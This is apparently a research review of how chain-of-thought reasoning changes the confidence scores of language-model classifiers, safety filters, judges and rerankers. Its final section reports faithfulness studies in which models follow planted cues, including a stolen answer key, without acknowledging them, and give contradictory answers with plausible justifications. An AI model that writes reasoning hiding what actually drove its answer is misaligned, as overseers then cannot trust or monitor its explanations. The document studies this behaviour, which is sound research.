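| Reasoning with the answer hidden | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with as many random words hidden | 0.210 |

Hiding the answer restored almost all the lost ranking quality, while hiding random tokens had little effect. The answers given after reasoning were the same in each case, so changes in accuracy cannot explain the difference. The result was less clear on mathematics, where hiding random tokens did a lot of harm, perhaps because it removed necessary working.

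Confidence was lower on average when the reasoning was longer, probably because models write more about difficult questions. The length of the reasoning therefore does not explain the inflated confidence.

Sample agreement avoids the problem because separate chains can reach different conclusions. On the expert-knowledge questions, Gemma3-4B's majority answer was right only 18.6% of the time with direct answering, and the ECE of its sample agreement was 0.752. With reasoning, accuracy barely changed, at 20.3%, but ECE fell to 0.542. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, average agreement between runs fell from about 94% to about 75%. The greater disagreement revealed more of the model's uncertainty.

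Even after that improvement, the model was badly overconfident. Independent chains can all rest on the same mistaken belief, and sample agreement can't detect the resulting error. If a model wrongly treats friendly teasing as sarcasm, ten chains may contain ten sensible explanations for the same wrong label.

Built-in reasoning had a similar effect. Welch and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly with a version trained to reason. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 80.3%. The PRR of token probability fell from 0.432 to 0.011, so token probability could no longer rank the answers by how likely they were to be correct. The PRR of sample agreement, however, rose from 0.345 to 0.767.

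Text-only models show some sign of the same problem. Michael and colleagues had planned to measure the calibration of both token probabilities and verbalised confidence, but realised that a chain of thought biases the token probabilities if it names the answer. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, token probabilities tended to be higher than the confidence the models stated, and usually had a slightly worse ECE.

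### Agreement on a classification task

The pet breeds are the closest match to text classification in the study by Welch and colleagues, and there the advantage of sample agreement depends on what one needs it for. Reasoning lowered its ECE in all four models but also made it worse at ranking their answers. These are the PRRs:

| Model | Token probability, direct | Token probability, chain of thought | Sample agreement, direct | Sample agreement, chain of thought |
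|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.498 | 0.200 | 0.475 | 0.283 |
| InternVL3-9B | 0.624 | 0.078 | 0.448 | 0.343 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.525 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.644 | 0.010 | 0.382 | 0.328 |

Token probability with direct answering gave the best ranking in the table for every model, and it needs only one short answer. One possible reason is that writing out a description of the animal adds random variation, so that reasoning chains disagree even about animals the model would have recognised at once. Reasoning changed the accuracy of the majority answer by less than seven points in every model, raising it in three and lowering it in Qwen3-VL-8B.

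A second ranking measure, rank correlation with correctness, gave a milder result. For sample agreement, the correlation rose with reasoning in two models and fell in the other two. But token probability with direct answering still had a higher correlation than sample agreement with reasoning in every model. Direct answering is therefore worth trying first on tasks like this when the goal is to send the most doubtful labels to a person, even if sample agreement after reasoning has the lower ECE.

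## What does reasoning do to scores and strict decision thresholds?

Reasoning before the label tends to push a model's scores towards 0 or 1 and to make its ranking of the texts it is most confident about less reliable. Accuracy can still rise, because it depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. But reasoning usually lowers recall under a strict limit on false alarms. In the main study, average recall at a 1% limit was lower with reasoning for every model. Models that grade texts on a scale also tend to do better without reasoning, but small models that have to pick the better of two texts often need it. Training has narrowed the gap in some cases, but mostly hasn't closed it.

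### More accurate but less useful

Suppose a safety filter scores 1,000 safe texts and 100 unsafe ones, and its operator accepts at most ten false alarms, or 1% of the safe texts. The scores are spread out when the filter doesn't use reasoning, but with reasoning every text scores either 0.99 or 0.01.

| | With reasoning | Direct answering |
|---|---|---|
| Safe texts above 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| Unsafe texts above 0.5 | 85 | 80 |
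| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 96.8% | 94.5% |
| Safe texts above 0.8 | 20 | 5 |
| Unsafe texts above 0.8 | 85 | 50 |
| Recall under the 1% limit | 0% | at least 50% |

With reasoning, any threshold low enough to flag something produces 20 false alarms. Without reasoning, a threshold of 0.8 catches 50 unsafe texts and produces five false alarms. The limit allows five more false alarms, so a slightly lower threshold may catch more unsafe texts.

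The operator could do better than zero by flagging a random half of the 105 texts that score 0.99. On average, this would catch about 42 unsafe texts and raise ten false alarms. That is still worse than direct answering, and a filter that blocks people at random is hard to defend.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so extreme scores reduce it only when they make safe texts tie with or outscore unsafe ones. If reasoning turned every 0.8 into 0.99 and every 0.9 into 0.999, the operator could raise the threshold and flag exactly the same texts as before. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, likewise separates overconfidence, which rescaling can correct, from polarisation, in which the scores have collapsed to the extremes and the order is lost.

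A model that answers without reasoning can also be overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that answers directly, ranked unsafe texts well but had a high expected calibration error (ECE) and made many errors with confidence above 90%.

Reasoning does no damage if it produces few enough false alarms. If the filter had flagged eight safe texts in the example instead of 20, it would have caught 85% of the unsafe texts within the limit.

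### Safety and hallucination detection

Chegini and colleagues at Apple published the main study of this effect in October 2025. Their safety task was to judge whether a user's prompt or a model's reply was safe. In their hallucination task, the model saw a question, a source text and an answer, and judged whether the source supported the answer.

The experiments covered five ordinary models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a 32B Qwen model), and Llama models fine-tuned for each task on data with written reasoning. In both modes, the score was the token probability of the label.

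The fine-tuned safety classifier, Llama-3-8B, shows the largest loss. These are averages over nine sets of prompts and replies:

| | With reasoning | Direct answering |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 80.6 | 76.9 |
| AUROC, unsafe against safe | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at 5% false positives (%) | 46.0 | 62.6 |
| Recall at 3% false positives (%) | 32.2 | 54.8 |
| Recall at 1% false positives (%) | 13.8 | 40.0 |
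| Recall at 0.1% false positives (%) | 3.7 | 19.8 |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier with reasoning caught 76.9% of the unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. At a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of the safe texts, it lost most of its recall.

Fine-tuning seems to have made this worse. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model's recall at the 1% limit was 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without. Fine-tuning lowered recall with reasoning by 15.7 points and raised recall without reasoning by 8.2 points.

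The study covers nine models on safety and ten on hallucination detection. In all 19 cases, average recall at a 1% false positive rate was higher without reasoning. The difference ranged from 0.9 points, for Llama-3-1B on hallucination detection, to 26 points, for the fine-tuned safety classifier.

On hallucination detection, reasoning improved AUROC for seven of the ten models, so it ranked the texts better overall and made mistakes mainly at the top of the ranking. On safety, AUROC was higher without reasoning for seven of the nine models. Some of the accuracy gains on safety may therefore come from the 0.5 threshold suiting scores produced with reasoning better than direct scores. The smallest model, Llama-3-1B, was 65.8% accurate with reasoning and 54.5% without, yet its AUROC was 0.733 with reasoning and 0.801 without. Its direct scores separated safe from unsafe texts better, and a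 different threshold might have recovered much of the lost accuracy without any reasoning.

Reasoning did not always raise accuracy, either. On safety, it lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 77.7% for the original Llama-3-8B and from 81.9% to 80.2% for the distilled DeepSeek-R1.

Recall figures for individual datasets can be fragile. On XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, the fine-tuned classifier with reasoning caught 97.4% of the unsafe replies at the usual threshold but none at the 1% false-alarm limit. Direct answering caught 78.2% at that limit. The published percentages fit a set of 78 unsafe and 368 safe replies, so the limit allows three false alarms, and the result depends on the scores of four safe replies. The averages are more reliable, although they have a small flaw. The recall figures for the 8B and 70B fine-tuned models on FinanceBench, one of the hallucination datasets,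 are identical to the last digit, probably because of a copying error.

The clearest exception is CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19. At the 1% false-alarm limit, QwQ-32B's recall was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. The limit had little effect on the results with reasoning because, at the usual threshold, reasoning produced false alarms on 2.4% of the faithful answers, compared with an average of 17.3% on the safety sets.

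### How the score changes along the chain

To find the source of the extreme scores, Chegini and colleagues cut off the reasoning after every token and recorded the label probabilities at that point. In one example, the probability of the label "unsafe" for a harmless chatbot message rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end. When they averaged such traces over all the false alarms, for several models and both tasks, the probability of the wrong label rose steadily and ended close to 100%.

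They conclude that reasoning systematically inflates confidence in errors. The traces are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they cover only false alarms, which are cases where the final probability was above 0.5. The average therefore leaves out chains that started high and ended with the error corrected. This selection would make the average rise even if reasoning moved scores up and down equally often. How high the scores end is still informative, since a final score of 0.51 is enough for a false alarm.

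Corrections were common in their own counts. On safety, the original Llama-3-8B raised 1,095 false alarms when answering directly. Reasoning corrected 705 of them and created 63 new ones, leaving 453. Since this model's accuracy still fell, reasoning must also have made it miss more unsafe texts.

Reasoning can remove most false alarms and still ruin the ranking of texts by score. The remaining false alarms come with a plausible chain of reasoning, and their scores are as extreme as those of unsafe texts. Welch and colleagues showed, by hiding the answer, that token probability after a chain mostly measures how well the label fits that chain.

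*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found no rise in confidence during reasoning. A probe on the internal activations of a text-moderation model measured a confidence in "harmful" of about 0.67 both early in the chain and at the verdict. Probe readings and token probabilities are different measurements, so both findings may be right. The model's internal assessment could stay the same while the written chain makes one label increasingly easy to predict.

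### Stated confidence, stricter prompts and combined scores

Reasoning had the opposite effect on verbalised confidence. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a label and a confidence figure from 0 to 100, and used either that figure or the token probability as the score. These are average recalls on the safety sets at 1% false positives:

| Score | With reasoning (%) | Direct answering (%) |
|---|---|---|
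| Token probability | 16.8 | 30.6 |
| Verbalised confidence | 15.5 | 10.0 |

Verbalised confidence improved but remained the weaker score. Its recall was zero on five of the nine sets without reasoning and on four with it. The two kinds of score ranked the texts similarly overall, with rank correlations above 0.8, but verbalised confidence takes few distinct values. If a model gives 95 to most of the texts it flags, no threshold can separate those texts.

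The wording of the prompt also affects recall. With the plain prompt, which did not ask for a confidence figure, the recall of token probability after reasoning was 8.1%, about half the figure in the table.

Chegini and colleagues also told the model to answer "unsafe" only if its certainty reached a given percentage. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, requiring 90% certainty raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Direct answering gained less from the instruction but still performed better overall.

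Their other remedy was to run the model in both modes and average the two scores. Writing $r$ for the score after reasoning and $d$ for the direct score, the combined score is

$$s = \frac{r + d}{2}$$

When reasoning gives only 0.99 or 0.01, averaging its score with the direct score $d$ gives a flagged text $(0.99 + d)/2$ and a cleared text $(0.01 + d)/2$. Any flagged text with a direct score above 0.02 therefore ranks above every cleared text. In effect, reasoning sorts the texts into two groups and the direct score orders them within each group. This explains why the combination can beat both modes. On CovidQA, the combination raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%.

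Chegini and colleagues say the combination consistently matches or beats the better of the two modes. This is roughly true for QwQ-32B on hallucination detection, but less true for the ordinary models on safety. For Qwen2.5-32B, average recall at the 1% limit was 36.1% with direct answering, 33.0% with the combination and 24.1% with reasoning. For the two mid-sized Qwen models, the combination beat direct answering by about one point. The combination also takes slightly more computation than reasoning on every text, because the direct answer is an extra run.

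### Grading texts on a scale

The same loss of detail appears when a model grades texts instead of flagging them. Many developers use a language model as a judge, for example to mark a chatbot's replies from 1 to 9. The judge assigns a probability to every possible mark, and there are two simple ways to turn these into one score. The mode is the most probable mark, which is what one gets by reading the model's output. The mean weights every mark $k$ by its probability:

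$$\text{mean} = \sum_{k=1}^{9} k \, p(k)$$

Suppose a judge scores a reply 6 with probability 0.1, 7 with probability 0.5 and 8 with probability 0.4. The mode is 7 and the mean is 7.3. A rival reply with the probabilities of 6 and 8 swapped also has a mode of 7, but its mean is 6.7. The replies tie on the mode, but the means show that the judge leans towards the first. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues formally that many different distributions share a mode, so taking the mode discards whatever distinguishes them. If the judge reasons first and then gives both replies a 7 with probability 0.98, the means are almost equal as well.

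Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how much this matters in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They used GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained for evaluation, as judges. Each judge compared pairs of replies from RewardBench (2,985 pairs) and MT-Bench (1,132 pairs on which the human raters agreed). A judge was correct if it preferred the same reply as people did, and a tie counted as half correct.

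The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. Most of the difference came from ties. With direct answering, Llama-3.1-8B's mode tied on 35% of the RewardBench reply pairs, and the mean was correct on 69% of those pairs.

Reasoning narrowed the score distributions in every setting where Wang and colleagues measured their spread. When GPT-4o scored single replies from RewardBench, the average standard deviation, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. When the judges scored replies and the researchers used the mean of each distribution, direct answering beat prompted chain of thought in 30 of 40 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because they come from four models and two datasets, but the gains from direct answering were large for the three smaller judges.

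When the judge marked one reply at a time, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points if the score was the mean of the judge's probability distribution over marks, and by 1.4 points if it was the mode. Direct answering therefore helps mostly when the score is calculated from the full distribution, and someone who reads only the printed mark will see little difference between the two prompts.

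The study tested one reasoning prompt per setting and one reasoning chain per judgement, and it included no models with built-in reasoning. Averaging the marks from many chains might restore some of the spread. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) confirm that scores computed from the whole distribution usually beat single marks, but they do not address the effect of reasoning.

### Choosing between two texts

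When the judge had to name the better of two replies instead of marking them, the smaller models did worse without reasoning. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, using the mean in every case:

| Judge | Marking one reply: reasoning → direct (%) | Naming the better reply: reasoning → direct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 → 88.0 | 88.6 → 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 → 79.3 | 74.2 → 68.6 |
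| Mistral-7B | 63.8 → 72.1 | 63.9 → 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 → 75.2 | 69.7 → 48.8 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts demands more of a model, so for small models the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of detail. That is plausible for Llama and Mistral, but Prometheus is harder to explain. Its accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that simply could not compare texts would not do worse than chance, so Prometheus may have misinterpreted the answer format under the direct prompt.

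When a single prompt asked for two scores instead of a winner, reasoning was largely unnecessary. Without reasoning, Prometheus reached 70.8% and Llama reached 76.8%.

Other studies of judges are more favourable to reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on RewardBench and found that built-in reasoning made them more accurate and less easily biased. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counted a judgement as consistent if the reply with the higher mark also won the direct comparison. Removing the explanation made most judges less consistent. On the harder questions, it was mainly weaker models such as Qwen3-30B that became less consistent, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed as consistent or became more so. These results agree with Wang and colleagues about small models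 comparing pairs, but they concern verdicts and consistency, so they don't show how well the scores would perform under a strict threshold.

The number of texts to compare also seems to matter for a much newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. *DEPICT* (2026) uses it to score how well an image matches a caption. Reasoning pushed the answer probabilities towards 0 or 1. On two benchmarks where the model ranks many candidates, this produced ties, and no version with reasoning did better than the version without. On Winoground, where each image has only two captions, reasoning improved results by up to 5.5 points. One reason was that without reasoning, the model more often rejected both captions, which left two nearly equal low scores to compare.

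### Can training preserve the order?

Better training might fix the problem if it arises because models learn to write reasoning chains that end in a firm verdict. The most thorough tests come from search, where a model judges whether a passage is relevant to a query and the probability of "true" determines the passage's rank.

*Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) found that a model trained to reason ranked passages better with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it tended to score partly relevant passages as highly relevant. The paper proposed training on graded labels instead of "true" and "false".

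In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried that and two other remedies. They first trained seven Qwen models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to judge relevance either directly or after reasoning copied from one of two stronger models. They tested the models on three benchmarks, including BRIGHT, whose queries were chosen because they need reasoning. Direct judgments produced better rankings in 41 of 42 comparisons.

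The table shows how two of the remedies worked on DL19, a standard set of search queries. NDCG@10 rates the order of the top ten passages out of 100.

| Qwen3 model | Direct | Reasoning | Reasoning with reinforcement learning | Reasoning with a separate scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 71.4 | 60.1 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| 8B | 71.2 | 66.4 | 70.3 | 67.4 |
| 14B | 69.9 | 66.8 | 69.6 | 69.0 |

Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model mainly for correct labels, raised classification accuracy to the level of direct answering in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, but the ranking still trailed in all nine, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. The separate scorer also helped in most cases. It was a copy of the model that read the passage and the finished reasoning and produced only the label. Graded labels improved both reasoning and direct answering, but direct answering still led by 2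 to 11 points on DL19 and a similar set, DL20.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap persists. Their evidence supports this for the smaller models but is weaker for the 14B model with reinforcement learning. On DL19, that model's remaining gap of 0.3 points was much smaller than the standard deviation of 1.74 across three training runs of the direct 14B model. On DL20, the gap was 2.9 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. Larger models trained this way might close the gap, but nobody tested them.

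Their explanation is that relevance is a matter of degree, which written text conveys poorly. A model that answers directly computes the label from its internal state $h$. A model that reasons first has to express its assessment in a text $t$, and the step from $h$ to $t$ can lose information but not add any. This step preserves which side of the threshold a passage falls on, which is all a correct label requires, but it may lose the finer differences needed to rank two close passages.

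The argument is not conclusive, because the model produces the label from the query and the passage as well as $t$, so it could in principle recover the lost detail. Chen and colleagues present the explanation as a heuristic and leave open whether other designs could avoid the loss.

For a more direct test, they trained Qwen3-8B to write the label, then the reasoning, then the same label again. Ranking passages by the probability of the first label scored 72.7 on DL19, compared with 68.2 for the second, and the other two benchmarks showed the same pattern. Both probabilities came from the same model and the same output, so the difference must come from the label's position. But the second label follows the first label as well as the reasoning. The model may just be copying the first label, which would make the second label's probability uninformative whatever the reasoning contained.

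Training a safety classifier to reason has not solved the problem either. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which writes about 240 tokens of reasoning before judging a text or image. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false positive rate was limited to 1%. Sampling several reasoning chains would not help this model much, because two chains for the same text led to different verdicts only 2.5% of the time.

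Na's own classifier, which answers directly, detects harmful replies about as well as the reasoning classifier, with an average F1 of 77.3 compared with 76.6, and has an ECE of 4.3%. However, the two models differ in more than reasoning, and Na does not report the direct classifier's recall at the 1% limit. The comparison confirms that a trained reasoning classifier can have nearly useless scores, but it doesn't show how much better the direct classifier is under the same limit.

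Not every reasoning model behaves this way. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept more of the spread in their answer probabilities, while gpt-oss and Magistral did not. The paper suggests that training a model to weigh several options in its reasoning preserves the spread, but it observed finished models and did not test this with a training experiment. The pattern may not carry over to classification, since recall at the 1% limit fell from 39.9% to 22.3% for the distilled version of R1 that Chegini and colleagues tested on safety.

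Some of the lost information may still be in the reasoning chain. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested which signals separated wrong answers from right ones when vision-language models had answered "yes" after reasoning. On one benchmark, the uncertainty of the final answer had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance, while the average uncertainty over the chain reached 0.65 and the length of the chain 0.71. On the other benchmark, the three figures were 0.66, 0.76 and 0.71. The paper emphasises results pooled over both benchmarks, which make the contrast look larger (0.43, 0.79 and 0.78). All three pooled figures lie outside the range of the separate ones, in the direction that favours the chain, so they partly reflect differences between the benchmarks. Even the smaller differences suggest that a long or uncertain chain is a reason to doubt a "yes" that comes with a probability of 0.99.

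## How often does the written reasoning leave out what drove the answer?

When researchers plant a misleading cue in a prompt and a model follows it, the model often leaves the cue out of its written reasoning. For models with built-in reasoning, average omission rates range from about 1% to 75%, depending on the model, the cue and how researchers detect mentions. One large test without planted cues found signs of unfaithful reasoning in up to 13% of question pairs for an ordinary model, and in well under 1% for several reasoning models. Nearly all of these experiments use factual or exam questions, so they are only indirect evidence about classification.

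### Faithful, correct and convincing

Written reasoning is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the answer. Reasoning can be correct without being faithful. Suppose the prompt for the post about the late train also contains a note that an earlier annotator chose "sarcastic". The model writes that nobody enjoys a delay or a platform bench, and answers "sarcastic". The label is right and the argument is sound. But if the model would have answered "not sarcastic" without the note, the reasoning is unfaithful because it leaves out the note that drove the answer.

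Written reasoning can also be faithful and still rely on a bad rule. A model might write that a post is sarcastic because it begins with "Brilliant". If the model really decides that way, its reasoning is faithful, but the rule would mislabel "Brilliant, my sister passed her exam" as sarcastic.

Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is a reader's impression. In a study by Chochlakis and colleagues, for instance, experts still found GPT-4o's reasoning mostly plausible when the prompt contained scrambled examples.

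In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give four conditions for faithful reasoning: each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the reasoning must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. It need not describe every internal calculation. They say soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but then list it among the jointly necessary conditions. Soundness is better left out, because including it would make a model that accurately reported a bad rule count as unfaithful.

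Tests that cut or corrupt the reasoning check whether the answer depends on it. Planted cues check for missing causes.

### The planted-cue test

Nobody can simply look up what caused a model's answer, so experimenters add a possible cause that they control:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion that it is B.
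3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer in the cue.
4. Count how many of those chains acknowledge the cue.

With $a_0$ for the first answer, $a_1$ for the second and $c$ for the answer in the cue, the result is

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\#\{a_0 \neq c,\ a_1 = c,\ \text{cue acknowledged}\}}{\#\{a_0 \neq c,\ a_1 = c\}}$$

The rate is calculated only from the answers that switched. If a cue changes 20 answers in 100 and the model acknowledges the cue in 15 of those, the rate is 75%, and five of the 100 answers switched without an acknowledgement.

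The approach goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. For one cue, they reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question. This resembles the majority effect in few-shot classification. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers in their prompted chains of thought, never mentioning the order.

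*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to built-in reasoning, using six kinds of cue on questions from MMLU and GPQA. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25% of the time overall, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other papers cite these figures inconsistently. One gives 39% as R1's rate for a single kind of cue, and another gives 39% for Claude as well.

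Models with built-in reasoning may still mention cues more often than ordinary models do. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison by Chua and Evans (2025) in which R1 mentioned cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

### Twelve open-weight models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA without a cue and then with each of six cues. Five of the cues were text, and these switched 10,276 answers in total. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each chain relied on the cue to reach its answer. A second classifier, which he calls the pipeline, first looked for telltale phrases, then passed the remaining chains to a panel of three other models.

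| Where the suggested answer came from | Answers switched | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge (%) | Acknowledged, pipeline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata attached to the question | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader's key | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
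| All five | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

(The sixth cue moved the suggested answer to position A. It switched only 186 answers and added no text for a classifier to look for.)

Young suggests that models have more difficulty acknowledging social pressure than rule-breaking, perhaps because their training encourages them to discuss ethical problems openly. Chance may explain part of the difference. A model that is unsure of a hard question can change its answer at random and happen to choose the one in the cue. The test still counts this as a switch, and the chain correctly omits the cue because the cue didn't cause the change.

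Chance switches matter most for weak cues. When the cue was a supposed earlier answer, only 650 of 5,976 answers switched. If 2% of the answers, or about 120, would have moved to that option anyway, the Sonnet judge's rate for genuine switches would be 44% instead of 35.5%. For the stolen answer key, the same correction raises the rate by only three points. The 2% is invented, but Young does not estimate or subtract chance switches, so his rates for the weaker cues are probably too low.

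Results varied at least as much across models as across cues. The last column of the next table is calculated from Young's counts, assuming that every model completed all 2,490 runs with a text cue.

| Model | Answers switched | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge (%) | Silent switches per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 89.9 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 769 | 84.9 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 74.8 | 12 |
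| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 73.1 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 68.3 | 17 |
| QwQ-32B | 982 | 56.3 | 17 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 39.7 | 15 |

DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 have almost the same acknowledgement rate, but R1 switched silently twice as often because it followed more of the cues. Seed-1.6-Flash has by far the lowest acknowledgement rate, yet it made fewer silent switches than either Qwen model. The last column is more useful for estimating how many labels a stray remark in the prompt might change without the written reasoning mentioning it.

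Model size did not predict the rate. Young concludes that training methods matter more, which is plausible, but the twelve models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training. The newer model did better in both families where he compares generations, DeepSeek and Qwen.

R1's 74.8% is almost twice the figure from Chen, Benton and colleagues. Young's cues were more explicit, the service he used may have run an updated version of the model, and his judge may have applied a looser standard.

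### Acknowledged in the reasoning, missing from the answer

Many applications show users only the final answer, not the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the cue, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". The search covered almost the same set of cases, 10,506 in total.

| Cue words in the reasoning | Cue words in the answer | Share of cases (%) |
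|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4 |
| Yes | No | 55.4 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 |
| No | No | 11.8 |

In more than half of the cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed a cue that seems to be present in the reasoning. The share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a cue word, though 93% of its reasoning chains did. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest acknowledgement rate in *Lie to Me*, left the cue words out of the answer in 92.5% of cases.

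The type of cue mattered here too. When models followed the professor, 58.8% of cases had a cue word in both texts. When they followed the stolen answer key, 62.7% had one only in the reasoning.

The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so a model that replied with little more than a letter was following the instruction. The counts therefore don't establish that models suppress what they know, which is how Young describes this gap in *Lie to Me*. A classification prompt that asks for "the label and nothing else" will produce the same gap every time.

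The word search is also crude. It misses paraphrases, which is why Young calls it conservative, but it can also match words that have nothing to do with the cue. His list includes "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which turn up in ordinary reasoning about science, and a chain of several thousand tokens is more likely to contain one than a short answer is. The true gap could therefore be smaller than 55 points.

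### How the classifier changes the rate

The Sonnet judge and the pipeline scored the same chains, but their acknowledgement rates differed by 13 points overall and by 43 points for the professor's opinion. Young (2026) examined these disagreements in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. In 883 of the 2,034 professor cases, the pipeline counted an acknowledgement and the Sonnet judge did not, while the reverse happened in only two. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, which means agreement was barely above chance.

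The pipeline and the Sonnet judge were effectively measuring different things. If a model writes, "The professor favours B, but let me check," and then argues for B from the chemistry, the pipeline accepts the chain because it mentions the professor. The Sonnet judge is likely to reject it because the model presents the chemistry as its reason. The mention of the professor is a useful warning of outside influence, but the chain may still mislead a reader who takes it as an account of how the model decided.

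The choice of classifier also changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B comes first with the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh with the Sonnet judge. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* nevertheless describes the rankings as stable. Nobody labelled a sample of these chains by hand, so it is unknown which classifier is closer to human judgement.

Young also tested the phrase search without the panel of models, but the published results of this test conflict. The overall rate is 74.4%, which matches the figures for individual models, while the figures for individual cues, weighted by the number of cases, average about 82%. At least one set must be wrong, though this does not affect the comparison between the Sonnet judge and the full pipeline.

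For DeepSeek-R1 alone, the published rates are 39%, 59%, 74.8% and 94.8%, and the last two come from the same chains of thought. A difference between two papers' rates is therefore weak evidence of a difference between two models unless both papers used the same cues and classifier.

### Contradictions without a planted cue

Real prompts rarely contain hints such as a note about a stolen answer key. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on plainly worded questions. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X, and used similar pairs of questions about dates and places. One answer should be yes and the other no. Some models systematically gave the same answer to both and wrote a plausible argument each time.

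Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The reasoning in one run was that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of one in the southern. The right answer to the reversed question was "yes", but the model still answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs. The reasoning in one of those runs was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

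The study covers 4,834 such pairs and 15 models, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

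| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, built-in reasoning off | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, built-in reasoning on (1,024 tokens) | 0.04 |

A lean towards "yes" or "no" regardless of the question is a form of label bias, so this test is closer to classification than the planted cues are. The models never gave the lean as a reason. In the three models where the researchers tried a second judge model, the rates changed by at most 0.1 points, probably because telling whether a chain of reasoning supports "yes" is much easier than telling whether the model relied on a cue about a professor.

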